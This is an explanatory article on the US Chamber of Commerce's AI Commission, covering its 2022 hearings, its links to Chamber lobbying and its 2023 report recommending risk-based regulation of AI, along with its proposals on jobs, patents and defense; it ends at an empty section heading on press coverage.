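# The US Chamber of Commerce AI Commission and its 2023 report on regulating AI

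## The founding of the Commission and its hearings in 2022

The US Chamber of Commerce set up the Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation in January 2022 to advise lawmakers on artificial intelligence. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat John Delaney and the Republican Mike Ferguson, led it. The Commission held five hearings in 2022, and in March 2023 it published a report urging risk-based regulation, meaning stricter rules for uses of AI that are likely to cause more harm. The Chamber also lobbies on AI in its own name, and that lobbying is separate from the Commission's advice, even where the same people worked on both.

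The Chamber is a private federation of businesses, founded in 1912, and not a government body despite its name. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that sent a witness to one of the hearings, says the Chamber represents over three million businesses and organizations. Critics dispute that figure because a much smaller number of large companies supplies most of the money. The Chamber usually spends more on federal lobbying than anyone else, but it fell to second place in 2022, behind the National Association of Realtors, according to Roll Call's *U.S. Chamber dips to second place in K Street spending* (2023). Its technology policy arm, the Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC), published the Commission's 2023 report. Jordan Crenshaw, C_TEC's vice president, told Congress in *Trustworthy AI House SST Testimony* (2022) that the center aimed to promote technology's role in the economy and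 to "advocate for rational policy solutions."

In early 2022 the United States had no general law on AI, though existing laws on discrimination and consumer protection applied to AI systems. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 coordinated federal research and directed the standards agency NIST to write a framework for managing AI risk, but the framework was voluntary and NIST was still drafting it that September. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in February 2022, would have required large companies to document the harm their automated decisions could do in impact assessments, but it never passed. The EU AI Act was still a draft from 2021 that sorted uses of AI by risk. New York City had already passed a law in late 2021 requiring employers to have an outside auditor check automated hiring tools for bias. In PYMNTS's *US Chamber of Commerce Creates AI Panel*, Pablo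 Molina of Drexel University was pessimistic about US rules on AI and privacy but said 2022 might still bring some very basic federal regulation.

### The launch and the members

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) announced the Commission on January 18. Its name at first included the word "Competition," which later became "Competitiveness." The members were to collect comments, meet researchers and hold hearings around the country, then recommend "durable, bipartisan AI policy solutions." TechTarget's *New U.S. Chamber of Commerce commission to promote AI* reported that they were writing mainly for federal policymakers and expected to finish by late summer or early fall.

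In 2019, the Chamber had already issued ten principles for governments considering action on AI. Two of them, being mindful of existing rules and adopting risk-based approaches, reappeared in the Commission's own plan for regulation. The other eight covered topics such as research funding, open government data, flexible privacy rules, intellectual property and the free flow of data across borders. The Commission had a different job, which the launch announcement described as bringing in voices from "within and outside industry."

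The launch announcement did not call the Commission independent of the Chamber, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Report and Recommendations* describes the commissioners' task as giving "independent, bipartisan recommendations," and a notice on its cover says that the contents reflect the Commission only. However, the Chamber had formed the panel and set its mission, and members of the public sent their comments to a Chamber email address. Tom Quaadman, the Chamber executive who oversaw C_TEC, made the separation less clear in August 2022, when he called the Commission's work a "next step in the U.S. Chamber's leadership" that built on the 2019 principles and wrote that the Chamber would see to it that "our recommendations produce actions" (Quaadman, 2022). At the launch, Kashyap Kompella, an analyst who follows AI policy, had told TechTarget to expect a report that voiced the views of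 the Chamber's stakeholders. This doesn't prove that the Chamber dictated the result, but the claim to independence rests largely on the word of the people making it.

Delaney had worked on AI policy for years. As a congressman from Maryland, he founded the House AI Caucus in 2015 and relaunched it in 2017 with a Republican co-chair, Pete Olson of Texas, according to the Office of Congressman John K. Delaney's *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*. In December 2017, the two joined three senators in introducing the FUTURE of AI Act. The bill would have required the Commerce Department to appoint an advisory committee, which would have had 18 months to make recommendations on jobs, privacy, competitiveness and bias. It had eight House cosponsors and did not advance after May 2018, according to ProPublica's *H.R.4625*. By then Delaney was running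 for president as a technology optimist who wanted government to prepare, and he said in Axios' *The AI-optimist for president* (2018) that doing nothing would also have consequences.

The committee in that bill looks much like the Commission that Delaney came to lead, except for a large difference in membership. The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young Introduces Bill to Promote and Understand the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) lists labor and civil liberties groups among the committee's intended members, while the Chamber's panel had neither.

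Ferguson had a background in health care, telecommunications and lobbying. He represented a New Jersey district from 2001 to 2009, sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee and was vice chairman of its health subcommittee, according to the National Italian American Foundation (NIAF) biography *Mike Ferguson*. He then ran a government affairs firm. In June 2016 he joined the law firm BakerHostetler as a senior advisor and head of its Federal Policy team, according to Today's General Counsel's *Former U.S. Congressman Mike Ferguson Joins BakerHostetler* (2016). The team lobbies for the firm's clients. When the team got a new leader in January 2023, BakerHostetler (2023) said that Ferguson had led it "from 2016 to 2022," but did not say in which month he left. He was very likely running a lobbying practice when the Chamber launched the Commission, and perhaps through all five hearings. The launch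 announcement described him only as a former representative.

The Commission began with eleven members, counting the co-chairs, and ended with twelve.

| Employer | At the launch, January 2022 | In the report, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 4 (Bank of America, IBM, LiveRamp, Salesforce) | 5 (the same four, plus LinkedIn) |
| Universities | 2 (Carnegie Mellon, University of Texas at Austin) | 2 (the same) |
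| Think tanks | 3 (American Enterprise Institute, Mercatus Center, RAND) | 3 (American Enterprise Institute, Brookings, R Street Institute) |
| Co-chairs | 2 | 2 |

Chris Meserole of Brookings was the one member added. The other changes were to two members' jobs: Osonde Osoba left RAND for LinkedIn, and Adam Thierer left George Mason University's Mercatus Center for R Street. By the end, companies employed half of the ten ordinary members. David Hirschmann, C_TEC's president, wrote in the report's foreword that the panel drew on business, academia and civil society, but the civil society members all came from think tanks, two of which (the American Enterprise Institute and R Street) favor free markets. No union, consumer group, civil rights organization or small business had a seat.

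### The five hearings

Most of the easily found testimony comes from C_TEC. Michael Richards, its executive director of policy, summarized each hearing for the Chamber's website and chose the quotations. The Austin summary links to a full transcript, and the Chamber posted a video of the Cleveland hearing. The summaries of the other three hearings have no transcript attached.

The first hearing, on global competitiveness, regulation and fairness, took place in Austin, Texas, on March 10, 2022. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Livestream* (2022) notice listed 18 witnesses, including staff of Google, Microsoft, SAP and General Motors. Iwao Fusillo, the chief data and analytics officer of General Motors, said the country had no AI regulation yet, but regulators had signaled it was coming and companies like GM were already building internal compliance programs. Charlie Burgoyne, founder of the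 AI company Valkyrie, wanted an approach to regulation between those of China, where companies collect personal data with little regard for privacy, and Western Europe, where in Burgoyne's view the data protection law GDPR had "totally destroyed" groups trying new uses of machine learning. Richards (2022) reported the claim about GDPR without giving evidence for it.

On April 28 the Commission met at the Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital system in Ohio, to hear about health care and the workforce. Lara Jehi, the clinic's chief research information officer, described algorithms that the clinic had built during the COVID-19 pandemic. Without them, nurses would have had to set aside all other work to deal with COVID-19. The algorithms ranked patients by need, so that staff "got to the sickest patients" in time, and a person still made the final decision. The clinic's data also showed infections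 growing faster in poor neighborhoods nearby, and the clinic sent buses there to offer tests. Jehi was describing her own institution's tool, and the summary by Richards (2022) has no figures on patient outcomes. Thierer, a commissioner, was impressed. *What I Learned About the Power of AI at the Cleveland Clinic* (Thierer, 2022) called the rapid advance of AI "a moral and ethical imperative," echoing the clinic's chief executive.

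The later panels in Cleveland were about jobs. Almutwakel Hassan, a student of statistics and machine learning, warned that mass use of AI would "almost certainly" widen the gap between the richest and the median American unless someone took steps to prevent it. Cheryl Oldham, the Chamber's vice president for education policy, testified before the commission her employer had created and asked for training programs that were "more authentically employer-led." The Chamber later publicized the testimony in an article, *Making AI Work for the Labor Market* (2022).

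The sharpest criticism came at the hearing in Palo Alto, California, on May 9, which covered the benefits of AI, competitiveness, the future of work and bias. The agenda in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Livestream* (2022) notice listed OpenAI, Amazon, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Salesforce, which employed one of the commissioners. Doug Bloch, political director of a regional council of the Teamsters union, dismissed most talk of robots taking jobs as hyperbole. He said the bigger threat to union members was that "the robots will come and supervise through algorithms and artificial intelligence." He described a union contract that already barred an employer from firing workers based on surveillance technology or an algorithm. To fire someone for dishonesty, a supervisor had to have seen the dishonest act directly. Bloch wanted collective bargaining and government regulation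 to spread such protections, and he wanted workers to have a say over the data they generate.

Two other witnesses in Palo Alto questioned how far companies' assurances could be trusted. Katya Klinova of the Partnership on AI told the commissioners that it is often hard to tell technology that helps workers from technology that replaces them, so any company can claim to be selling the first kind. Klinova proposed giving workers a part in developing and deploying the systems, since they know best which ones help. Jacob Snow, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, argued that facial recognition should be off limits. "Any tool that can find a missing person, can find a political dissident," Snow said in testimony excerpted by Richards (2022). To its credit, C_TEC's summary gave all three critics generous space, but they appeared as witnesses for a few minutes each and had no vote on the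 recommendations.

The Commission then went to London on June 13 to hear testimony on financial technology and competition between countries. Speakers got about ten minutes each, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Commission on Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation (London, UK)* (2022). Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, compared the use of AI in finance to the crisis of 2008, when the people who took the risks were not the ones who bore the losses. Véliz said that a bank using AI to reduce its own risk may be "just pushing risk on the shoulders of individuals." Véliz also objected to the idea of a race with China, which came up in most of the hearings, and argued that democracies should export privacy rather than compete with an authoritarian model. Philip Lockwood, NATO's deputy head of innovation, said the EU's draft AI Act would affect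 NATO's work considerably even though it exempted military uses, because private companies now develop most of the AI that armed forces want, and they develop it for commercial purposes, which the draft did cover (Richards, 2022).

The last hearing, in Washington on July 21, dealt with AI governance, patents and national security. Suzanne Clark, the Chamber's president, opened it by promising "to not just produce a white paper but to really turn it into action" (Richards, 2022). Andrei Iancu, a former director of the US Patent and Trademark Office, said that the founders' patent code was not written with software or AI in mind and that modernizing it was "a matter of immediate national security." He raised two questions for Congress: whether AI algorithms should be patentable, and whether an algorithm that invents something should be able to hold the patent. Eight witnesses spoke on national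 security, several of them from companies that sell AI to the government. Benjamin Harvey, founder of AI Squared and a former data science chief at the National Security Agency, recalled being unable to get results into analysts' software fast enough, and thought that faster delivery might have prevented injuries and deaths among troops. Colin Carroll of Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles, considered immigration policy the main danger and predicted that without reform, China and India would become the centers of AI research by the end of the decade. The Commission drew on the patent and defense testimony in its own recommendations.

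The commissioners said they heard from "over 87" expert witnesses; the U.S. Chamber of Commerce later told Congress there were 87. The agendas of the four American hearings list nearly 70 people, of whom only Bloch was from a union. The Commission also issued three requests for information, in which it asked the public to answer set questions in writing. The first was about how to define AI. It was issued with the launch announcement and closed on February 18, 2022. The commissioners' executive summary gives the number of requests but not the subjects of the other two.

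### The Chamber's lobbying before the report

The Chamber cited the Commission in testimony to Congress before the findings were ready. On September 29, 2022, Crenshaw testified for the Chamber before a House subcommittee on trustworthy AI. In the transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Trustworthy AI* (2023), Crenshaw presents the Commission as evidence of the Chamber's commitment to ethical standards and promises its recommendations for early the next year. In the meantime, Crenshaw said, the Chamber wanted federal money for research, better access to government data, and shared computing power. The Chamber also praised NIST's framework for being voluntary and cautioned Congress that privacy rules might cut off data that trustworthy AI systems need.

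Crenshaw had distinguished between the two bodies until Representative Bill Foster asked about mathematics teaching. Crenshaw replied that "one of the things that we found out through our AI Commission" was that the country would lose the race for talent unless it fixed its immigration system. Carroll had told the Commission much the same in July, but the commissioners had not yet published any findings, so Crenshaw was presenting testimony as a finding.

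In the second case, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) sent the Commerce Department comments on AI exports on October 17. The Chamber listed its ten principles from 2019, then described the Commission and its "independent, bipartisan recommendations," and asked the department to promote "flexible" and risk-based regulation. The Commission had not yet recommended anything. Its standing still helped the Chamber somewhat, because officials who read the Chamber's requests would also have read a description of an independent inquiry into the same subject.

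Besides these public appearances, the Chamber lobbied on AI regulation in the last three months of 2022, according to its disclosure for that period, the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2023). The disclosure also lists the Algorithmic Accountability Act, possible legislation on facial recognition and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of nonbinding principles published that October. It does not show which side the Chamber took. The lobbyists listed for the science and technology entries included Crenshaw, Quaadman and Richards. Richards had chosen the quotations in all five hearing summaries.

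## The report's plan for regulating AI

The Commission, convened by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published its *Report and Recommendations* on March 9, 2023. The twelve members wanted the government to apply existing law to AI first, write new law only where existing law left a gap, and keep the strictest duties for uses that could seriously harm people. They also warned that "a failure to regulate AI will harm the economy."

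### The five pillars

The commissioners gave lawmakers five principles, which they called pillars.

To the commissioners, efficiency meant that agencies should enforce existing laws first and then look for gaps, because laws on discrimination, credit and consumer protection apply whether a person or a machine makes the decision. They admitted that this enforcement and review would cost money, and cited a Stanford review that had found a "serious resource shortage" in the government's work on AI. They also thought some compulsory disclosure was necessary, because regulators can't tell whether a system breaks the law if they know nothing about how it works.

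Neutrality means that laws should address what an AI application does to people, whatever technique it uses. Legislators should pass new laws only as necessary. The commissioners gave deepfake pornography as an example of a gap in existing law. Almost every state had a law against sharing intimate images without consent, but few laws covered faked ones, and legislators could simply amend the laws they had. The commissioners compared AI to the early internet, which they believed heavy regulation could have stopped from becoming commercially viable, though they gave no evidence for this.

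Proportionality is risk-based regulation, and most of the detail in the plan belongs to it.

Collegiality means that agencies should share the work and coordinate it. Health regulators understand medical AI and financial regulators understand lending, but the commissioners thought that single agencies lacked the expertise to handle AI alone and might contradict each other. They suggested that Congress consider a body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, through which several departments jointly review foreign investments in American companies for national security risks. An agency with AI expertise would chair the new body, and each member agency would send an official with real authority and a budget. NIST would keep definitions and standards consistent. Unlike the investment committee, which reviews individual deals and can lead the president to block them,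 the new body would coordinate policy. The commissioners did not propose that it review individual AI systems.

Flexibility means encouraging soft law, which companies, technical experts, civil society and government would write together. The commissioners preferred it because voluntary standards are quicker to revise than statutes. They expected the country to "largely rely on self-policing and self-regulation" because of the pace of change.

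### The definition of AI and C_TEC's letters

The Chamber's influence on the Commission's text is easy to see in the recommendations for defining AI in law. C_TEC answered the first request for information in February 2022 with a letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It asked for a definition that was not "overly broad" and that concentrated on systems that "learn and adapt over time." A year later, the commissioners recommended that definitions "should not be overly broad" and should "focus on systems that learn and adapt over time." They also repeated, almost word for word, C_TEC's sentence saying that a definition should be flexible enough for technical progress and precise enough for legal certainty.

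The phrase would leave out software that only follows fixed rules. C_TEC had complained that the definition in the EU's 2021 proposal could cover "a simple digital wristwatch." But developers often train a model once and leave it unchanged while customers use it. It isn't clear that such a model adapts over time, as C_TEC's own definition requires, and the commissioners did not settle the question.

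The commissioners credited C_TEC in more than forty footnotes, but their main text often presents C_TEC's opinion as a common one. They wrote that "several stakeholders" found definitions of AI like those of the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, too broad or complex, but the footnote cites only a letter from C_TEC. In that letter, C_TEC had called a definition by the OECD's expert group "strong," although it also asked for more focus on learning systems. The commissioners also wrote that "many endorse" limiting impact assessments and audits to high-risk uses, and again cited only C_TEC.

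The commissioners sometimes borrowed carelessly from C_TEC's letters. They strongly supported regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. But they first explained sandboxes as "regional hubs" for training, representation and "digital equity." Those words come from C_TEC's second letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment around fairness and ethical concerns around AI and global competitiveness* (2022), where they were part of an answer to a different question, about how to keep research talent in local areas. Before giving the usual meaning, the commissioners also repeated C_TEC's example of a sandbox, a collection of anonymized health data owned by the insurer Anthem, even though it involves no regulator.

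None of this proves that the Chamber dictated the report. The commissioners borrowed other points about the definition from the consulting firm Deloitte and a trade group of test publishers. They also went further than C_TEC, which wanted companies to produce impact assessments only for high-risk uses. The commissioners wanted an assessment in every sensitive area to find out which uses were high risk, which would cover many more systems. Still, they gave great weight to submissions from their own host, and Richards, who had summarized their hearings for the public, signed both letters.

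### How the risk scheme works

The scheme has three tiers: low to medium risk, high risk and unacceptable risk. To place a use of AI in a tier, a company would first check whether the use falls in a key area: legal rights, safety, freedom, or access to housing, education, employment and health care. If it does, the company would have to carry out an impact assessment.

Commenters had pointed out that, within health care, AI that directly affects a patient's care is riskier than AI that helps researchers early in developing a drug, because the drug must still pass clinical trials. The commissioners therefore wanted the risk tier to depend on the effect on "the individual and communities," and wrote that no use would be high risk merely because of its area.

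If the assessment finds a high risk, the developer and the deployer must meet legal requirements for safeguards and disclosure before launching the system. The commissioners gave these duties to the companies so that individual users would not have to protect themselves. They did not list the duties, so Congress would have to define most of them. Elsewhere, the commissioners mentioned transparency and being able to explain a system's results.

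For lower-risk uses, the commissioners relied on soft law such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. A NIST case study describes how Workday, a human resources software company, organized its risk evaluations around the framework's categories and wrote a questionnaire for checking the AI tools it buys from other developers. Workday was an early supporter of the framework, so its experience is a poor guide to what a reluctant company would do.

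The commissioners wanted few outright bans. They accepted bans on conduct that is already illegal and on extreme practices like those the EU proposed to prohibit, such as government-style social scoring and subliminal manipulation. They argued that any wider ban would leave the technology to countries with fewer scruples. They also made an exception for areas of AI that the government might need to control itself, as it does nuclear weapons.

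The commissioners also worried that companies would avoid building high-risk systems, including some that the country needs for national security. To prevent this, they suggested that the government consider safe harbors, which would protect a company from some legal consequences if it investigated the risks thoroughly and respected the rights of the people affected. They did not say which legal consequences these would be.

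The commission was stricter with the government than with business. It wanted agencies to vet AI systems for impact and accuracy, and report on them, before using them in high-risk settings.

### The case against mandatory audits

Julie Dawson of Yoti, a digital identity company, had argued at the London hearing for independent audits to make sure companies identified risks properly. The commissioners decided against requiring them, at least until there were agreed standards. In cybersecurity, an auditor can check a company against established international standards. AI had nothing comparable, so the quality of audits would vary, and a company could choose an auditor whose methods favored it. AI auditors also had no professional body to train them or hold them to ethical rules. The commissioners feared bad audits would reduce trust in AI.

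The commissioners drew part of this argument from Evangelos Razis, a manager at Workday, which had a commercial interest in the issue because it sells the kind of software that audit laws cover. Workday (2023) itself made the same case in June, urging policymakers to "avoid premature third-party audit requirements." But the commissioners were right that AI audits lacked a standard. Mona Sloane, an AI expert at New York University, also said that "there is no standard for AI audits currently," as the HR Policy Association reported in March 2023. The commissioners overstated the point slightly by describing NIST's framework as still under development. NIST had released it in January 2023, as they noted in a later chapter.

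A bigger weakness in the argument is that if nobody agrees on how to measure bias in an AI system, a company that assesses its own system has the same difficulty as an outside auditor, and also has a reason to want a good result. The commissioners answered that many organizations already carry out impact assessments for privacy and data security and could add questions about bias and fairness. That makes assessments practical to introduce, but not more reliable than audits.

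The commissioners opposed mandatory audits only "in the absence of an agreed-upon framework or uniform standards," a condition that applies less now than it did in 2023. In June 2025, *Workday Sets the Standard for Responsible AI with Dual Governance Accreditations* (Allen, 2025) reported that Workday had passed two outside checks of its AI governance program, one using ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the other using NIST's framework. Workday publicized the results as independent verification, but these checks look at how a company manages AI in general, so they can't establish that a particular hiring tool is fair.

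### Providers, deployers and the people affected

The commissioners wanted any AI law to separate the duties of the provider from those of the deployer. A provider may sell a general tool with a low-risk purpose, and its customer, the deployer, may then use it for something riskier. The deployer chooses the data, configures the system, decides how to use its predictions and knows what it has told the people affected. The commissioners concluded that the deployer has the most control over possible harm.

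This argument is convincing for a general tool, but less so for a product that a provider designs for one sensitive task. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them. Workday denies it, and the court has not found any discrimination. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a judge has let several claims under California and federal disability law proceed and dismissed others. The publication also warned that an employer's contract with its software supplier may not give the employer the evidence to explain why a tool rejected someone. Without that evidence, the employer deploying the tool would know less than the commissioners assumed.

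The commissioners adopted several ideas from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They recommended telling people in plain language that an automated system is being used to evaluate them, what role it has in the decision, who is responsible for it and why it produced its result. People should also be able to request an accommodation and information about the data collected on them. The recommendation's heading also includes "redress, and remediation", but its text contains no appeal procedure, compensation or right to sue.

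### A résumé-screening tool under two schemes

Suppose a software company sells a retailer a tool that scores résumés and rejects the lower half before a recruiter sees them. The software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

Suppose a retailer buys a tool from a vendor to screen résumés. Under the Commission's plan, existing law would apply first. If the tool screened out people with disabilities who could do the job with a reasonable accommodation, the retailer might be breaking the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had warned in 2022 that buying such a tool from a vendor is no defense. Next, the law would require an impact assessment because employment is a key area. The commissioners did not say whether the retailer or the vendor should do it. A tool that rejects people without human review would very likely count as high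 risk, and the companies would have to meet the extra duties before launch. If the tool only ranked the résumés and a recruiter read all of them, the assessment might find a lower risk. In that case, applicants would still get notice, but the other standards would be voluntary.

The assessment could also lack the data needed to test the tool for bias. Such a test requires knowing the applicants' race and sex, and the commissioners reported that vendors often avoid collecting this data because of privacy laws. They raised this as a problem for New York City's audit law, but it applies equally to a company checking its own tool.

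The EU's 2021 proposal, by contrast, would have automatically treated both versions of the tool as high risk, because its list of high-risk uses included AI for "screening or filtering applications," as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*.

| Question | The Commission's plan | The EU's 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Does the definition of AI cover the tool? | Yes if it learns from data, probably not if it follows fixed rules | Probably yes in both cases |
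| Who decides whether it is high risk? | The company, through an impact assessment | The law |
| What must happen before launch? | Safeguards and disclosure, which Congress would have to specify | Risk management, data checks, documentation, human oversight, a conformity assessment and registration |
| Must an outside body check it? | No | No, the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own conformity |

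The commissioners criticized the EU's list as too broad, wrongly stating that it covered "all AI uses" within fields such as education and employment. Their later chapter on the proposal correctly describes it as covering only "certain AI systems" in each field. DGB, the German trade union confederation, and UNI Europa (2021), a European federation of service workers' unions, found the list too limited. DGB wanted the high-risk category to include every AI system that makes decisions affecting an employment relationship.

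The Commission's approach would spare harmless tools some paperwork, which would help small companies. The EU's approach is easier to enforce, because a regulator only has to show that a tool screens applications, without disputing the company's view of the risk. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it softened the rule by adding exceptions for some uses on the list. Résumé screening is still likely to count as high risk, since under European Commission guidance none of the exceptions covers a tool that screens apprenticeship applicants' résumés.

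### Self-policing and large-scale risks

The commissioners argued that too little regulation would be bad for business because legal uncertainty discourages companies from adopting AI, distrust discourages the public, and states and cities fill the gap with an "uneven patchwork" of laws. They did not recommend preemption, in which federal law would override those laws. Their arguments are hard to reconcile with their expectation that the country would rely mostly on self-policing. In one passage, they even proposed industry frameworks "as an alternative to rulemaking" in specific areas.

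The commissioners argued that soft law does not rule out new statutes where the public needs protection, and that existing laws remain binding throughout. A company that polices itself badly could therefore still face a discrimination suit. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and the part of the plan meant to prevent harm depends on companies reporting their own risks honestly. A company takes on extra duties only if it rates its product as high risk. The commissioners saw the need for a check on these ratings, but wrote only that disclosure requirements "may be necessary" so that agencies or "independent third parties such as NIST", which is in fact a government agency, could review the assessments. They also reported that many civil society groups wanted companies to prove that a system would not violate people's rights before using it. The commissioners did not adopt that standard,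 and did not explain why.

The plan also works poorly for general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. A company that releases such a model has not yet chosen a use for it, so there may be no key area and no impact assessment. If someone later used the model to attack computer networks across the country, the damage could be enormous, but a process for assessing how a tool treats job applicants or patients would be unlikely to predict it. The commissioners add to the problem by treating a provider's general tool as low risk until a customer decides otherwise. The EU's 2021 proposal had much the same gap because it also classified AI by its intended use. The Commission finished its hearings four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its report mentions ChatGPT only briefly, as an everyday example of AI.

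The commissioners proposed the coordinating body partly because they recognized that the generative models underlying many new systems would affect the work of many agencies. Their exception for nuclear-style controls could also apply to the most dangerous models, but they gave no examples of AI that might need such controls and did not say which agency should look for it.

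## The report on jobs, patents and defense, and its reception

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's AI Commission also gave lawmakers about 35 pages of advice on workers, competition with China, patents and defense. Much of this advice is to spend public money or admit more skilled immigrants, and very little of it would restrict companies.

### Jobs

The commissioners argued that AI "is best positioned to augment the workforce, not replace it." They reasoned that when a machine takes over part of a job, it usually makes the person more productive at the rest. At the Cleveland Clinic, for example, software looks for blocked blood vessels in patients who may be having a stroke. When it finds one, it alerts a team of doctors and puts them in a virtual chat room, where they review the case and confirm the diagnosis.

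The commissioners' statistics were mostly about predictions that had gone wrong. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation over the next 20 years. They put insurance underwriters among the workers most at risk and considered recreational therapists the safest, but the number of underwriters had since grown by 16.4% and the number of recreational therapists had fallen by 8.9%. The commissioners took these figures from a 2022 article in IndustryWeek. The figures are good evidence that researchers can misjudge a single occupation, but they don't test the 47% estimate, which covered hundreds of occupations and a period with a decade left.

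The other two examples are weaker. The commissioners wrote that McKinsey changed course in 2017, first finding that technology could automate half of all work activities by 2055 and then, 11 months later, that it would displace between none and a third of them. But both findings could be right, because the first is about what machines could do and the second is about what employers would probably do with them. The commissioners also pointed to Amazon, which by its own account had added more than 520,000 robots and over a million jobs. But Amazon's sales grew enormously in those years, and a company with flat sales might have used the robots to cut staff.

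All of this evidence predates ChatGPT, so it is of little help in judging the effects of software that can write and program. The commissioners partly recognized this, writing later in the same chapter that AI might affect law, journalism and "even computer coding," and that "certain jobs will be displaced by AI." When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) announced the report, Delaney went further and listed "potential large scale job disruptions" among the challenges.

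The commissioners' first remedy was better data. They suggested giving employers incentives to share their hiring expectations, because employers often know which skills they will need in a few years, while workers choosing a course usually don't. For schools, they recommended more mathematics and problem solving, and lessons about AI for all students. One witness had pointed out that many schools have no computer science teacher, which makes computer science classes a poor way to reach everyone. The commissioners also suggested working with social media influencers to teach the public about AI.

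For workers who lose their jobs to AI, the commissioners suggested benefits like those of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that since the 1960s had offered retraining, wage subsidies and other help to workers displaced by foreign trade. They did not mention that the program had stopped accepting new petitions in July 2022, after Congress let its authority lapse. They acknowledged that many retraining programs have had limited success, and blamed general courses designed without input from the companies that were hiring. Thierer, one of the commissioners, was also cautious, writing in the R Street Institute's *U.S. Chamber AI Commission Report Offers Constructive Path Forward* that past programs had often failed to identify the skills workers would need.

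The commissioners also complained that the tax code favors investment in equipment over investment in workers' skills, which pushes businesses to replace people. This was an unusual complaint from a panel with five company employees, although the tax credits for training they suggested would also lower companies' taxes.

The commission was less receptive to organized labor. It quoted Bloch, the Teamsters official, on supervision by algorithm and the need for collective bargaining. But it responded by recommending that workers learn about the risks and limits of AI, and the workforce chapter has no recommendation on bargaining or workers' control of their data.

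To relieve the shortage of AI specialists, the commissioners wanted changes to the H-1B visa, which lets employers hire foreign graduates for specialized jobs, subject to an annual cap. They suggested giving preference, for up to ten years, to people with data science training while Americans acquired the same skills. Alternatively, Congress could create a new visa category for AI workers or exempt them from the cap. Karan Kanwar, chief executive of Wing AI, had told the commissioners that it took six years, a 500-page petition and $15,000 in legal fees to stay in the country after attending university there. The commissioners did not discuss the usual objection to H-1B visas, that some employers use them to hold down wages.

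### Patents

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing how the invention works. Section 101 of US patent law defines which kinds of invention qualify, and courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, including steps a person could carry out mentally. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. The inventor must add something beyond routine and conventional steps.

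This is a problem for AI because many AI systems do things that a person could do by thinking. Wen Xie, a witness at the Washington hearing, told the Commission that American law therefore tends to treat them as abstract ideas. China and Europe exclude mental processes too, Xie said, but they grant patents on AI. Xie wanted Congress to amend Section 101 to say that computer structures and hardware are eligible for patents.

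The commissioners agreed that the patent system was "antiquated," but some of their own figures show that *Alice* had not stopped people from trying to patent AI. The US Patent and Trademark Office counted 80,000 applications involving AI in 2020, 150% more than in 2002. Many of those applications may have failed, and inventors might have filed more under clearer rules.

The law also has to settle who counts as an inventor. Stephen Thaler applied for two patents on inventions that he credited to DABUS, an AI system he had created. The patent office refused, and in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) a federal appeals court upheld the refusal because the Patent Act requires an inventor to be human. The court did not decide whether inventions people make with the help of AI, which are much more common, can be patented.

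The commissioners described these problems at length but recommended little. They asked policymakers to clarify the eligibility rules but did not say how, and did not adopt Xie's amendment. They noted that patents could protect only part of the field because so much AI development is open source. Their only request on inventorship was that Congress consult the people affected before changing the law. They also wanted more money and technical expertise for the patent office, and suggested provisional approvals for inventors facing long delays.

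Finally, they asked for action against "industrial espionage of U.S. patents." Anyone can read a patent, so they probably meant the theft of trade secrets.

### Defense

In one of their starkest warnings, the commissioners wrote that machine learning systems "often fail in unpredictable and unknowable ways," that such failures could be catastrophic in military use, and that an accident could rapidly escalate a conflict. They wanted the United States to invest heavily in new ways of testing these systems and to promote international norms of openness about how countries test them. They proposed no similar investment for civilian AI, even though it relies on the same methods and can also fail unpredictably.

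The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. One of them requires that people be able to turn off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The commissioners thought the department's later guidance on applying the principles was too abstract, and suggested that the department adopt the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, particularly for its riskiest and most widely used systems.

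The commissioners also wanted the United States to lead in writing an international code of conduct that would protect human rights while promoting innovation and trade. They doubted how much it could achieve, since adversaries might ignore it, and they called global governance of military AI "difficult, if not impossible." In the meantime, they wanted countries to apply existing treaties and laws to AI weapons. They did not propose a specific limit on weapons that choose their own targets.

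The commissioners thought it was a mistake to fear that China's close integration of civilian and military industry would overtake the American system. In their view, the Pentagon needed to simplify its purchasing, make better use of private companies' expertise, and share data between weapons systems so that each new one did not start from nothing. They did not explain how the Pentagon could buy AI faster while testing it more thoroughly. Agreeing on the tests before a purchase might help with both, but without such an agreement, the pressure to deliver could easily cut the testing short.

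The war in Ukraine had shown how useful it is for allies to have weapons that work together. The United States and other NATO members had each set up funds for military innovation, but they coordinated these funds very little. The commissioners recommended that the United States open its investment opportunities to companies from NATO countries, and that those countries do the same. Some American defense companies would probably dislike the extra competition, so this recommendation was less friendly to domestic business than most of the others.

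### Press coverage and praise from people with ties to the Commission

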